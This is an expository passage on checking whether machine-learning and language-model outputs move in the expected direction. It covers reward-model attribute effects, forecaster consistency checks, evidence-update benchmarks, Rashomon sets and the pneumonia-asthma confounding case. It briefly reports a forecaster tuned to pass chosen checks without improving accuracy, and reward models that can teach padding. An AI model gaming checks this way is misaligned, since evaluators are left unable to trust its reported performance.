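Replacing only a word or two changes the text less. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) tests language models that judge how well a piece of evidence supports a claim. Each of its 198 pairs has one claim that matches the strength of the evidence and one that overstates the evidence, for instance by turning "may" into "will" or a range into a single figure. The overstated claim should get the lower score. Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, broke this rule less often on average when the prompt drew attention to the strength of the claim. A direction check therefore tests a language model together with its prompt,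 so changing the prompt is a reason to repeat the check.

### Rewriting a text twice

Nobody can make a whole answer more helpful by swapping one word. Developers of language models face this problem with reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a reward model that favours long answers can teach the language model to pad. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, measure how the score responds to an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, such as positive sentiment. They call the result a causal effect, meaning an effect on the model's score and not on anything in the world. They compare three estimates:

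1. The naive estimate is the average score of the answers that have the attribute minus the average score of those that lack it.
2. For the one-rewrite estimate, a language model rewrites each answer to reverse the attribute and change nothing else. The estimate is the average difference in score between the version with the attribute and the version without it.
3. For the two-rewrite estimate, the language model then rewrites the rewrite to restore the attribute. The estimate compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original.

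The naive estimate measures an association, so if the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negative reviews. Rewriting a review once keeps the topic the same, but GPT-4o, the rewriting model, also corrects typos without being asked to. A second rewrite addresses this by putting both texts through the same correction.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly matter to a reward model. The team added typos only to reviews that do. One review scored as follows:

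| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2.0 when measured with one rewrite, but the difference is zero with two. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" in the second rewrite. Both rewrites contained the unwanted change of meaning, so it largely cancelled.

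The cancellation depends on two assumptions. Suppose the score is a sum A + B, where A depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never alters, such as the topic, and B depends on features that rewriting may alter, such as spelling. For an answer that has the attribute, the two differences are

one rewrite: A(with) − A(without) + B(original) − B(first rewrite)

two rewrites: A(with) − A(without) + B(second rewrite) − B(first rewrite)

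The last two terms in the second line cancel on average, assuming that the score is such a sum and that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.

Either assumption can fail. Suppose GPT-4o's helpful rewrites are 50 words longer than its unhelpful ones, and the reward model adds 0.01 per word. The estimated effect of helpfulness then includes 0.5 that comes from length. Or suppose politeness raises the score only for badly spelled answers. Both rewrites are well spelled, so the two-rewrite estimate is zero. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, and do not claim that real rewrites always satisfy them.

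### What RATE found about length

As the team put typos into a larger share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and one-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, the team replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length, and drew sets of 9,374 reviews in which the long ones were increasingly positive. The naive estimate for length was highly sensitive to this correlation. The one-rewrite estimate drifted downwards but stayed near zero, and the two-rewrite estimate did not drift.

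A checker can use this test when the true effect is unknown. If the checker selects texts so that the attribute correlates more strongly with something else, a good estimate of the attribute's effect should not change.

Reber and colleagues then examined several leading reward models and found that the naive estimates were much larger than the two-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. One model, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. The two-rewrite estimates show less improvement on length than the naive estimates do, and they indicate that the model may have begun to penalise complexity.

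The conclusion about length is plausible but less certain than the results on typos, because nobody knows the true effects for these reward models. The first assumption is also doubtful for length. A rewriter that shortens an answer has to drop details, and one that lengthens it again may add padding instead of restoring them. The small effect could then mean that reward models don't reward padding, even if they do reward the extra information in answers that were originally long.

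The wording of the instruction matters for the same reason. "More helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are instructions for different edits, so checks that use them measure responses to different attributes. An entry in a table of expectations should quote the instruction word for word.

RATE reports averages, so opposite responses can cancel, as they do in a partial dependence plot. But it can also report the effect separately for answers that originally had the attribute and those that lacked it, and the two effects can differ substantially. Counting the signs of individual pairs is riskier than with numerical inputs, because the rewriting errors cancel only on average. Cost is seldom an obstacle. For example, rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

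### Forecasts that should move one way

Some texts contain a quantity that a checker can vary directly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast the men's 100-metre record for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, changing only the year in each question. A record can't get slower, so the expected direction follows from the meaning of "record" and doesn't depend on an expert's judgement. They asked 50 sets of questions like this, including how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year.

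They scored each set of five forecasts as (1 − ρ)/2. Here ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the years, with its sign set so that the expected order gives ρ = 1 and the reverse order gives −1. A score above 0.2 counted as a strong violation. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts scores only 0.05, whereas moving the last forecast to the front scores 0.5. Ties in an otherwise correct order can raise the score to about 0.15 at most, so they never count as strong violations. (If all five forecasts are equal, ρ is undefined, though the forecasts are consistent.)

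GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations in 42% of the question sets and GPT-4 in 16%. These rates are for temperature 0, where a model's word choice is least random, with each forecast taken as the median of three runs. At temperature 0.5, with the median of six runs, the rates were 26% and 12%. For GPT-4, the difference is only two question sets.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail. They made ten altered versions of each suspect's record, five more serious and five less serious, for example by adding a prior crime or replacing a felony with a misdemeanour. A worse record should never improve the decision. At temperature 0, the model broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. In one case, it denied bail on the original record but granted it when another crime was added.

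The 5% includes cases where the model changed its answer from "no" to "undecided" for a worse record. Only 10 of the 78 suspects had an outright switch between yes and no. The rate is per suspect, and each suspect had at least five altered versions that could break the rule, so the rate per comparison may be as low as 1%. At temperature 0.5, there were 21 violations and 2 outright switches. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did better here than on forecasts because a few fields describe each suspect, so a simple, mostly consistent rule is easy to apply. They still consider even one such reversal unacceptable in a real court.

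### Later tests of forecasters

A forecast can also be checked against a forecast of a broader event. A team that wins the World Cup must have survived the group stage, so the probability of winning can't be higher. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If the narrower event has probability p and the broader one has a lower probability q, their measure works out as

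−2 × ln[√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]

This is about 0.01 for 60% and 50%, which is the threshold used for a failure. The pair 4% and 1% also reaches the threshold, because an error of a few points matters more when an event is very unlikely. The threshold leaves room for noise, since a forecaster that gives a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in the next is not badly flawed.

In tests of eight language models, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For some checks the correlation was above 0.9, but others provided little signal about accuracy. A forecaster built to adjust its answers to pass chosen checks improved on those checks but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. A model tuned to pass a direction check may therefore have learned little beyond how to pass it.

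Models can answer much more consistently when related questions are asked in the same chat. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on three rules of probability, including monotonicity, with ten scenarios per rule. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

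The separate-chat figure probably includes some noise, because even a tiny inconsistency allows a guaranteed profit. But a lender should still test in separate chats, because real applications arrive one at a time. In a shared chat, a model can use its earlier answer to make the next one consistent.

### Does stronger evidence raise the probability?

Many uses of language models depend on the models responding sensibly to new evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. One added sentence was evidence for the statement, and another was evidence against it. The tests covered 15 combinations of model and set-up, including the recent models gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash. In all 15, the model's estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

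That average can hide reversals. It is the mean of the rise after the supporting sentence and the fall after the opposing one, so it equals half the gap between the two final probabilities. Suppose a model starts at 70%, and moves to 65% after the supporting sentence alone and to 25% after the opposing sentence alone. Its average movement is 20 points in the right direction, even though the supporting sentence lowered its probability by 5 points.

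Introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 cases. This wording also made reversals more common in the seven set-ups that ran locally or through coding tools. Jhang therefore describes the effect as partly a change of direction, not just a smaller response to hearsay.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report a much worse result. Their benchmark mainly measures whether models overrate good outcomes, but it also includes 96 items arranged in four-step ladders of evidence. The probability should rise, or fall, steadily from one step to the next. Five models reversed the expected direction at these rates in English:

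| Model | Reversals |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% |
| Mistral Large | 27.8% |

The same models rarely broke a simpler rule, that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. Their violation rates were between 0% and 10%. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the training that follows a model's initial training corrects single-step inconsistencies more readily than those spanning several steps.

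The rates may also come partly from the items, because five models from three companies are unlikely to have nearly the same weakness by coincidence. The 96 items form 24 ladders with 72 pairs of neighbouring steps, and 33.3% of 72 is 24, or one pair per ladder. If one step in each ladder added nothing relevant, and the scoring counted an unchanged answer as a reversal, a model that responded perfectly would have a reversal rate of 33.3%. It would have the same rate if the answers should fall in eight ladders but the scoring counted rises as correct. The paper includes neither the ladder items nor a rule for scoring ties. Ties are likely to be common because language models often answer in round numbers.

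Another result in the same paper also makes a true rate of 30% surprising. A single favourable sentence raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points on average, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. But Gemini's reversal rate rose to 47% in Japanese, so the English items can't explain all the reversals, although the translation might explain the rest.

Cho and Koshiyama have released the items and responses, so someone could determine whether the items are causing the reversals by listing which pairs each model reverses. If two models each reversed a random third of the 72 pairs, they would have about 8 in common. An overlap of 20 would suggest that the items are at fault. Until someone checks this, the 30% figure only weakly supports the claim that these models respond to evidence the wrong way.

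Ladders are hard to write well. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) uses four levels for questions whose answers are already known: no added information, neutral background, a short summary of evidence, and further facts with analysis. Neutral background has no expected direction, so a checker should leave that step out of the count or mark it "no expected sign". A language model writes the texts without knowing how the question turned out, because a writer who knows may include hints. In an earlier version the writer did know, and an audit found explicit hints in only 1.67% of cases, but according to the paper such audits are insufficient.

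Some labels will be wrong no matter how carefully someone writes the items. Jhang read 20 evidence sentences without seeing their labels and agreed with the labels on 17, judged two sentences to have no effect, and thought one pointed the other way. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to move in the wrong direction on about 5% of items. A checker should also decide in advance how to treat ties, where the model's answer doesn't change. An answer that starts at 100% can't rise, so staying there after supporting evidence is not a failure.

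### Telling a wrong direction from random variation

Suppose adding a sentence about a steady new job to an applicant's letter lowers the model's predicted risk by 5 points on average. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the risk will appear to rise in 24% of comparisons between one run of each version. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces this to about 1%. A test based on single runs can therefore find a large share of reversals in a model whose average response is always in the right direction.

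The checker can separate the two in four steps:

1. Run each version several times, and compare the difference between the averages with its standard error.
2. Run the unedited text against itself in the same way. The share of apparent violations is the false-alarm rate.
3. Repeat the test with several wordings, and make the edit within each wording.
4. Rerun any pair that fails and judge it by the new runs alone, since a search through many pairs will pick out the unlucky ones.

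Fluri and colleagues carried out the second step for a related check, whether GPT-3.5-turbo gives the same forecast when the wording changes. Four paraphrases of a question produced strong violations about 30% of the time, compared with 6% when they asked the same question four times, so randomness explained at most a fifth of the violations. This step is needed even at temperature 0, because OpenAI's models still varied somewhat at that setting.

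The third step matters because extra runs of one wording only make the answer for that wording more precise. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three workplace dilemmas. In one, a support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and the extra cost rises through five levels, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They wrote five paraphrases of each level and ran each one 100 times. Within a single level, changing only the paraphrase moved the share of runs in which a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. If a checker had worded the low-cost and high-cost versions differently, the wording could easily have decided the result.

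To measure monotonicity, they average over the paraphrases and divide the net change by the total movement. If the agent recommends the plan in 20%, 40%, 30%, 60% and 80% of runs at the five steps, the net change is 60 points and the total movement is 20 + 10 + 30 + 20 = 80, which gives 0.75. If the true rate never changed, random variation alone would add about 7 points of back-and-forth movement, so they subtract that from the total and get about 0.83. They treat backtracking no larger than the noise as zero. The correction makes the score too high for a model whose true rate changes a lot, because noise rarely reverses a large step.

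Only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9. But steady movement in either direction can score well, so a direction check must also test whether the change has the expected sign. Most of the models recommended the plan less often as it became more expensive, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 96% to 2%. GPT-5.4 recommended the plan least often at the fourth step, then more often at the most expensive step. Libert and colleagues also average over paraphrases before they calculate the score, which can hide a reversal that occurs in only one wording.

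How much random reversals matter depends on how the lender uses the model. If the lender averages ten runs for each letter, the checker should test the average response. If the lender runs the model only once per letter, about one applicant in four in the example above would get a higher predicted risk with the sentence about the new job than without it. The checker should report that share as well as the average direction.

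## Tracing the cause of a direction that looks wrong

Suppose a sweep shows that predicted risk falls as debt rises, the opposite of the direction in the lender's table. Adding a constraint that forces the curve upwards may be the wrong remedy, because the cause could be an unlucky training run, a mislabelled column or the lender's own past decisions. The curve may also be correct and the loan officer's expectation mistaken.

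The checker should begin by training the model again, because a direction that changes from one training run to the next may need no further explanation. If it persists, the checker should look for errors in the records, then find out how the cases got into the records and what people did about those cases afterwards. If none of this explains the direction, either it is a real exception or the expectation was wrong.

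### Retraining the model

The checker can retrain in three ways and repeat the sweep after each:

1. Change only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a neural network's starting weights. If the direction changes, it was an accident of training.
2. Keep the seed and draw a new set of records at random from the old one, with replacement. If the direction changes, it depended on a few particular cases.
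3. Train other kinds of model that are about as accurate. If the direction changes, it depended on the shapes that the first kind of model can produce.

A couple of retraining runs is too few. If one retrained model in five responds in the opposite direction, there is an 11% chance that none of ten runs will show it, and about a 1% chance that none of twenty will.

Equally accurate models can have different attribution scores. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tables of measurements, changing only the starting weights. The networks they kept were within 5% of the best one's accuracy and gave nearly identical outputs, but their attribution scores often differed on which inputs mattered most. When two networks shared an important input, its score almost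 always had the same sign in both for the breast tumour and radar signal data, but sometimes not for the dry bean data.

The number of training cases matters too. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP scores from similarly accurate models on five datasets. The scores varied widely with fewer than 128 training cases and became more alike with more data. The paper compared only the sizes of the scores, so 128 cases is not a threshold for trusting a direction.

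### Asking every good model

Retraining produces only a few of the models that fit the records well. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, consider all of them. They choose a family of models, such as linear regressions, and a largest acceptable error ε. The good models are all those in the family whose average loss on the data, L(h), is no larger than ε:

R(ε) = {h : L(h) ≤ ε}

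Statisticians call R(ε), the set of good models, a Rashomon set. For a given case, an input's attribution score has a consensus sign if it is positive under every model in the set or negative under all of them. A computer finds the lowest and highest scores that any model in the set gives. If the lowest is negative and the highest is positive, the score has no consensus sign.

The same search works for the change in output when an applicant's debt goes from 20 to 30, even though the sign of an attribution score is not a direction. The method only requires that the quantity for an average of several models equal the average of the quantities for each model. A change in output meets this requirement.

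For a linear regression with two inputs, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient w of the best model can vary among the good models within

w ± √(δ / (1 − ρ²))

where δ is the extra mean squared error that the checker tolerates and ρ is the correlation between the inputs. In Vanhove's simulation, x1 had a true coefficient of 0.4 and the noise had a variance of 12.25. Suppose the checker tolerates an error 1% above the minimum, so that δ is about 0.12. With uncorrelated inputs, the coefficient is between 0.05 and 0.75 in every good model, and the sign is settled. With a correlation of 0.98, it runs from about −1.4 to 2.2.

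More data would not narrow that range, because it depends on the tolerance, ε, and not on the number of cases. With enough cases, a statistician might be sure that the best model has a positive coefficient while models 1% worse still disagree about the sign. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good rule for choosing ε. For house prices, they looked for a value that could be raised slightly without losing many of the statements on which the models agreed.

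One study fitted additive models to 1,446 house sales and counted a model as good if its error was within $200 of the best model's, a tiny margin for houses priced from $50,000 to $500,000. For the cheapest house, the best model lowered the predicted price because there was no garage, but other good models raised it for the same reason. For one of the most expensive houses, every good model raised the predicted price because of the very large garage.

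Another test used models trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score the risk that an arrested person will reoffend. COMPAS had given a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences a score of 6 out of 10, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences a 3. In the best imitation, race accounted for part of the difference. When the team allowed a 2% increase in the loss, some models gave race the opposite sign, but the younger man's age raised his score in all of them. This doesn't rule out that COMPAS uses race, because the imitations had 7 inputs and COMPAS has 137.

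For random forests, the team trained 1,000 trees on census data and considered every forest made of at least 798 of them. One person's self-employment lowered the predicted chance of a high income on average, but raised it in some forests. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so they are much more alike than forests trained on separate samples. Disagreement among such similar forests is strong evidence that the sign of an effect is unsettled, but their agreement is weaker evidence that it is settled.

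The test reports no sign if even one good model in 1,000 differs from the rest. Laberge and colleagues defend this rule because the exception is also a good model, and a slightly stricter ε would exclude it if it were less accurate. The rule makes sense for checking whether the records determine the sign, but it doesn't justify the lender's own model, which still lowers the predicted risk of real applicants as their debt rises. When good models differ in sign, the lender can switch to one with the expected direction and lose almost no accuracy.

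### Errors in the records

If all the good models share a direction that looks wrong, the cause is probably in the records. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as safer came from a project whose records contain several of the usual causes. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. The team wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients, using up to 46 findings about each, and tested them on the other 4,352. When the models had to pick out the same share of patients as likely survivors, their error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

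The database used zero for both normal and missing values. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later fitted an additive model with a few interactions to the same records and noticed an odd curve for heart rate. In those records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120, so a sweep across that range would produce a curve unsupported by data.

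*Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU* (2024) describes a similar fault in intensive-care records. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3, for a completely unresponsive patient, to 15. Staff cannot score a heavily sedated patient accurately, and they sometimes enter 3 or 15 instead of marking the score as unavailable. False 3s make low scores look safer than they are and false 15s make high scores look more dangerous, so enough of these errors could reverse part of the curve.

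To find missing values that were recorded as real measurements, the checker plots how often each value occurs and looks for spikes at zero or at the ends of the scale. The checker then moves the suspect entries into a separate "not measured" input and retrains the model. If the expected direction returns, the missing values caused the wrong direction.

The quickest way to check for coding and unit errors is to follow about twenty cases from the original form to the numbers the model receives. Comparing sources also helps. If one branch of the bank enters monthly income in the yearly field, its applicants look very poor but repay normally, and retraining without that branch should restore the expected direction.

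An input can also contain information from after the moment of prediction, which modellers call leakage. Suppose the bank writes off defaulted loans and its system then resets those customers' debts to zero. In the records, customers without debt now default far more often than customers with large debts, so the model lowers the risk as debt rises. Modellers can test for this by rebuilding the input as it stood on the day of the application and retraining the model. The pneumonia data have a milder form of leakage, because they record each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A patient who got worse on the second day therefore has values that no doctor knew when deciding on admission.

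### Which cases reached the records

A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to. Suppose its officers interview each applicant and form an impression, but don't record it. Half of all applicants make a good impression. The officers approve everyone with a small debt, but approve people with a large debt only if they make a good impression.

| | Default rate, good impression | Default rate, poor impression | Rate in the records | Rate if the bank approved everyone |
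|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small debt | 4% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Large debt | 6% | 18% (never approved) | 6% | 12% |

Debt raises the risk for both kinds of applicant, but in the records, people with large debts default less often. The lender can test for this by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, which costs money, or by looking at records from a period when its rules were looser.

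The pneumonia project had the same gap. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) note in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that their records covered only inpatients. A "low risk" prediction meant a low risk of dying in hospital, and using it to send patients home assumed that they would do equally well there. The researchers planned to check that assumption with a second study that followed patients in both settings.

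### How asthma came to look protective

Ambrosino and colleagues worked on a program that learns if-then rules, such as one that rates patients with very low blood pressure as high risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, on one of the project's datasets the program learned a rule that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

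An invented example shows how treatment can reverse the direction:

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate with intensive care | 5% | 3% |
| Death rate without intensive care | 20% | 12% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Overall death rate | 6.5% | 10.2% |

Asthma patients have a higher risk of death than other patients, both with intensive care (5% compared with 3%) and without it (20% compared with 12%). But 90% of asthma patients receive intensive care, compared with 20% of other patients, so their overall death rate is lower (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, compared with 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.2%). A model given asthma status but not treatment predicts these overall rates correctly as long as hospitals keep treating patients the same way. If a hospital used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it would send its asthma patients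 home first, even though their risk of death without intensive care is 20%.

Comparing patients who received the same treatment would test for this cause. That would have been hard in the real study, because none of its 46 inputs recorded a treatment, and Caruana and colleagues report no death rates by type of care. Another possible explanation, which Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML*, is that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Doctors may also have admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia, which would be a case of selection. All of these could have contributed, but none makes the rule safe for deciding whom to send home.

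Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided not to use them on patients. Since the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the networks almost certainly had too. The team knew ways to correct that, but worried that the networks had learned similar patterns it couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, because anyone could see the weight and change it.

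The worry was justified, because the additive model of 2015 again gave asthma a protective effect and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says that the 1990s network had probably learned protective effects for chest pain and heart disease as well. The additive model was also slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these records (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), so its readable curves did not come at the expense of accuracy.

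### Curves that reveal treatment thresholds

Treatment can also change the shape of the curve for a numerical input. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for two such changes, a sudden jump and a peak followed by falling risk. Suppose the untreated risk rises steadily from 10% to 40% as a blood test gets worse, and at some round number doctors start a treatment that cuts the risk to 15%. The recorded risk rises until the test result reaches that number and then drops. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop.

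In the pneumonia records, patients with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds of death, those with asthma 20% lower and those with chronic lung disease 18% lower, after adjustment for the other recorded risk factors. These patterns did not depend on the kind of model, so retraining would not have exposed them. The risk also fell when creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail, rose above 5 mg/dL.

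The team then studied three successive collections of intensive-care records from one hospital, the latest with 76,540 hospital stays. In these records, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. The records also listed treatments, and the use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. Sodium showed a similar pattern. Patients above 155 mEq/L died less often than patients at 145, and the use of fluids to correct high sodium increased at about 150, where the risk began to fall.

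This explanation has more direct support than the one for asthma, because treatment changes near the same values as the risk does. This evidence isn't proof, since other things may also change at those values, and Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies. They suggest that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from treatment that now goes mainly to the sickest patients.

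In the oldest collection, the risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. Later those jumps became smoother, although the one at 80 remained. This also suggests that the jumps came from medical practice, which changes more in three decades than biology does.

A checker can automate the search. For a jump, the team replaced the step in the curve with a straight slope and compared how well the two versions fitted the outcomes. For reversals, they searched only for peaks, because a valley is often the healthy range, as with body temperature, where both extremes are dangerous.

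### Proxies, thin data and real exceptions

An input may also stand in for something that nobody recorded. In the 2015 pneumonia model, patients without a measurement of blood urea nitrogen, another kidney test, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the missing measurement is a proxy for the doctor's impression. To test such an explanation, the checker collects the suspected quantity for a few hundred cases, adds it to the model and sees whether the direction changes.

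A wrong direction is easier to trace when the cause is a lack of data. The same model's predicted risk rises steeply with age from 66 to 90 but drops after 100. Very few patients were over 95, and refitting the model on 100 resampled datasets gave error bars wide enough to fit a flat line. The predicted risk also jumps at 86, which is harder to interpret. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat people over 85 differently, or that the jump is an artefact, and recommend training on another sample to see whether it persists.

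Some surprising directions are correct. In a model trained on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the people with that many visits were dialysis patients, who come in once or twice a week, and the regular care they receive there may explain the lower risk. An explanation like this should make a prediction that the checker can test. If this one is right, the fall should disappear when the checker leaves out the dialysis patients.

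The expectation can also be the mistake. The same readmission model gives babies under two months a lower risk of readmission than older infants, although a doctor might reasonably enter newborns as high risk. The predicted risk is lower because hospitals don't discharge newborns who seem likely to need more care. The doctor's entry would have been based on how fragile newborns are, rather than on what happens to those who have gone home.

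### Choosing the repair

The right repair depends on the cause and on the decision that the model supports.

| Repair | When it is justified | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data | The checker has found the error and can recover the true values | New applications may contain the same error |
| Add an input | It accounts for the odd direction, and the lender will know its value when making the prediction | The new input needs its own direction check |
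| Drop the input | It leaks information from the future, or its values are unreliable | Other inputs may reproduce its pattern |
| Constrain the direction | Good models disagree about the sign, or independent evidence supports the expected one | The constrained effect may be zero when the true effect is large |
| Edit the fitted model | Experts know roughly how large the effect should be | The other parts of the model were fitted to suit the old effect |
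| Restrict the model's use | The records cannot answer the question for some group | Staff may use the model for that group anyway |
| Accept the direction | It is right for the decision at hand | The practice behind it may change |

The most obvious repairs are not enough in the asthma case. Nobody can correct the data, because that would mean withholding intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die. Adding intensive care as an input would separate the patients who received it from those who didn't, but nobody knows at admission who will receive it. Estimating what would happen to each patient without intensive care is a causal question.

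Dropping asthma from the model, or setting its effect to zero, removes the wrong sign, but the predicted risks are still wrong. If a tenth of the patients in the invented hospital have asthma, a model that ignores it predicts a risk of about 9.8% for everyone, although the risk at home is 20% for patients with asthma and 12% for the rest. Constraining the model so that asthma can't lower the predicted risk would have much the same result, because the best fit would then give asthma no effect. Experts could edit the effect to be positive, but they would need other evidence to determine its size.

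Caruana and colleagues also mention retraining without the asthma patients, which makes sense if doctors then decide about those patients without the model. Another option they list is to record every asthma patient as a death. This would raise the predicted risk, but it treats needing intensive care as equivalent to dying.

Test accuracy does not measure whether these repairs work. The patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set, so a model that predicts 6.5% for asthma will score better than one that predicts 20%, and a successful repair should lower test accuracy slightly.

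The original direction could stay if the model had a different purpose. The company that collected the pneumonia data wanted to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. Someone who only needs to forecast deaths under current care should use the 6.5% figure.

### Why deleting an input can leave its pattern

Other inputs can take over the pattern of a deleted input, just as the number of credit cards could take over from debt under a constraint. The pneumonia data contain an unusually clear example. Ten of the inputs are yes-or-no entries for diseases, including asthma, and another counts how many of those ten the patient has. Anyone who knows the count and the other nine entries can work out whether the patient has asthma. A 20% reduction in the odds corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.22, and

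−0.22 × asthma = −0.22 × (number of diseases) + 0.22 × (sum of the other nine entries)

If the modeller deletes the asthma input and retrains a logistic regression, the coefficients of the remaining inputs can change so that the model makes exactly the same predictions as before.

The remaining inputs usually reveal only partly whether a patient has asthma. Wheezing, for example, is more common in people with asthma, so a model without asthma and the count might lower the predicted risk for patients who wheeze, including some who don't have asthma. The modeller should keep the deleted column for testing, to find out how much of the pattern remains. One test is to compare average predictions before and after the deletion, as with a constraint. Another is to train a second model to predict asthma from the remaining inputs. If it succeeds, the first model can use the same information.

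Setting the asthma term to zero in a fitted additive model leaves the other terms unchanged, so they can't absorb the pattern as they could if the checker deleted the input and retrained the model. They may already contain part of it, though, because training spreads a pattern across the terms for related inputs. After the edit, the checker should therefore change asthma from "no" to "yes" and raise the disease count by one at the same time, as would happen on a real patient's form, and see which way the prediction moves.

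## When a model's direction can be read as a causal effect

A sweep is an experiment on the model, in which the checker changes one input and keeps everything else the same. RATE's rewrites are also experiments on a model, since they measure effects on a reward model's score. Suppose the lender is thinking of texting payment reminders to all its borrowers. Staff already send them to some people, so "receives reminders" is an input to the risk model. Switching it from "no" to "yes" shows how the prediction changes. It doesn't show whether a reminder would prevent a default, and the effect of reminders on actual defaults can have the opposite sign from their effect on the prediction.

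The two answers match only if the inputs and the outcome affect one another in particular ways. Causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect, help people check this.

### Four places an input can have in a causal diagram

Say that staff send most of their reminders to borrowers who have paid late before:

| | Have paid late before | Have not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all borrowers | 40% | 60% |
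| Share who receive reminders | 75% | 20% |
| Default rate with reminders | 18% | 4% |
| Default rate without reminders | 24% | 6% |

Reminders lower the default rate in both groups. But across all borrowers, 14% of those with reminders default and only 9% of those without, because the people who receive reminders were riskier to begin with. Late-payment history is a confounder, a common cause of the input and the outcome:

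reminder ← late-payment history → default

A model whose inputs include reminders but not the history will predict a higher risk for people with reminders, which is another example of the omitted-inputs problem.

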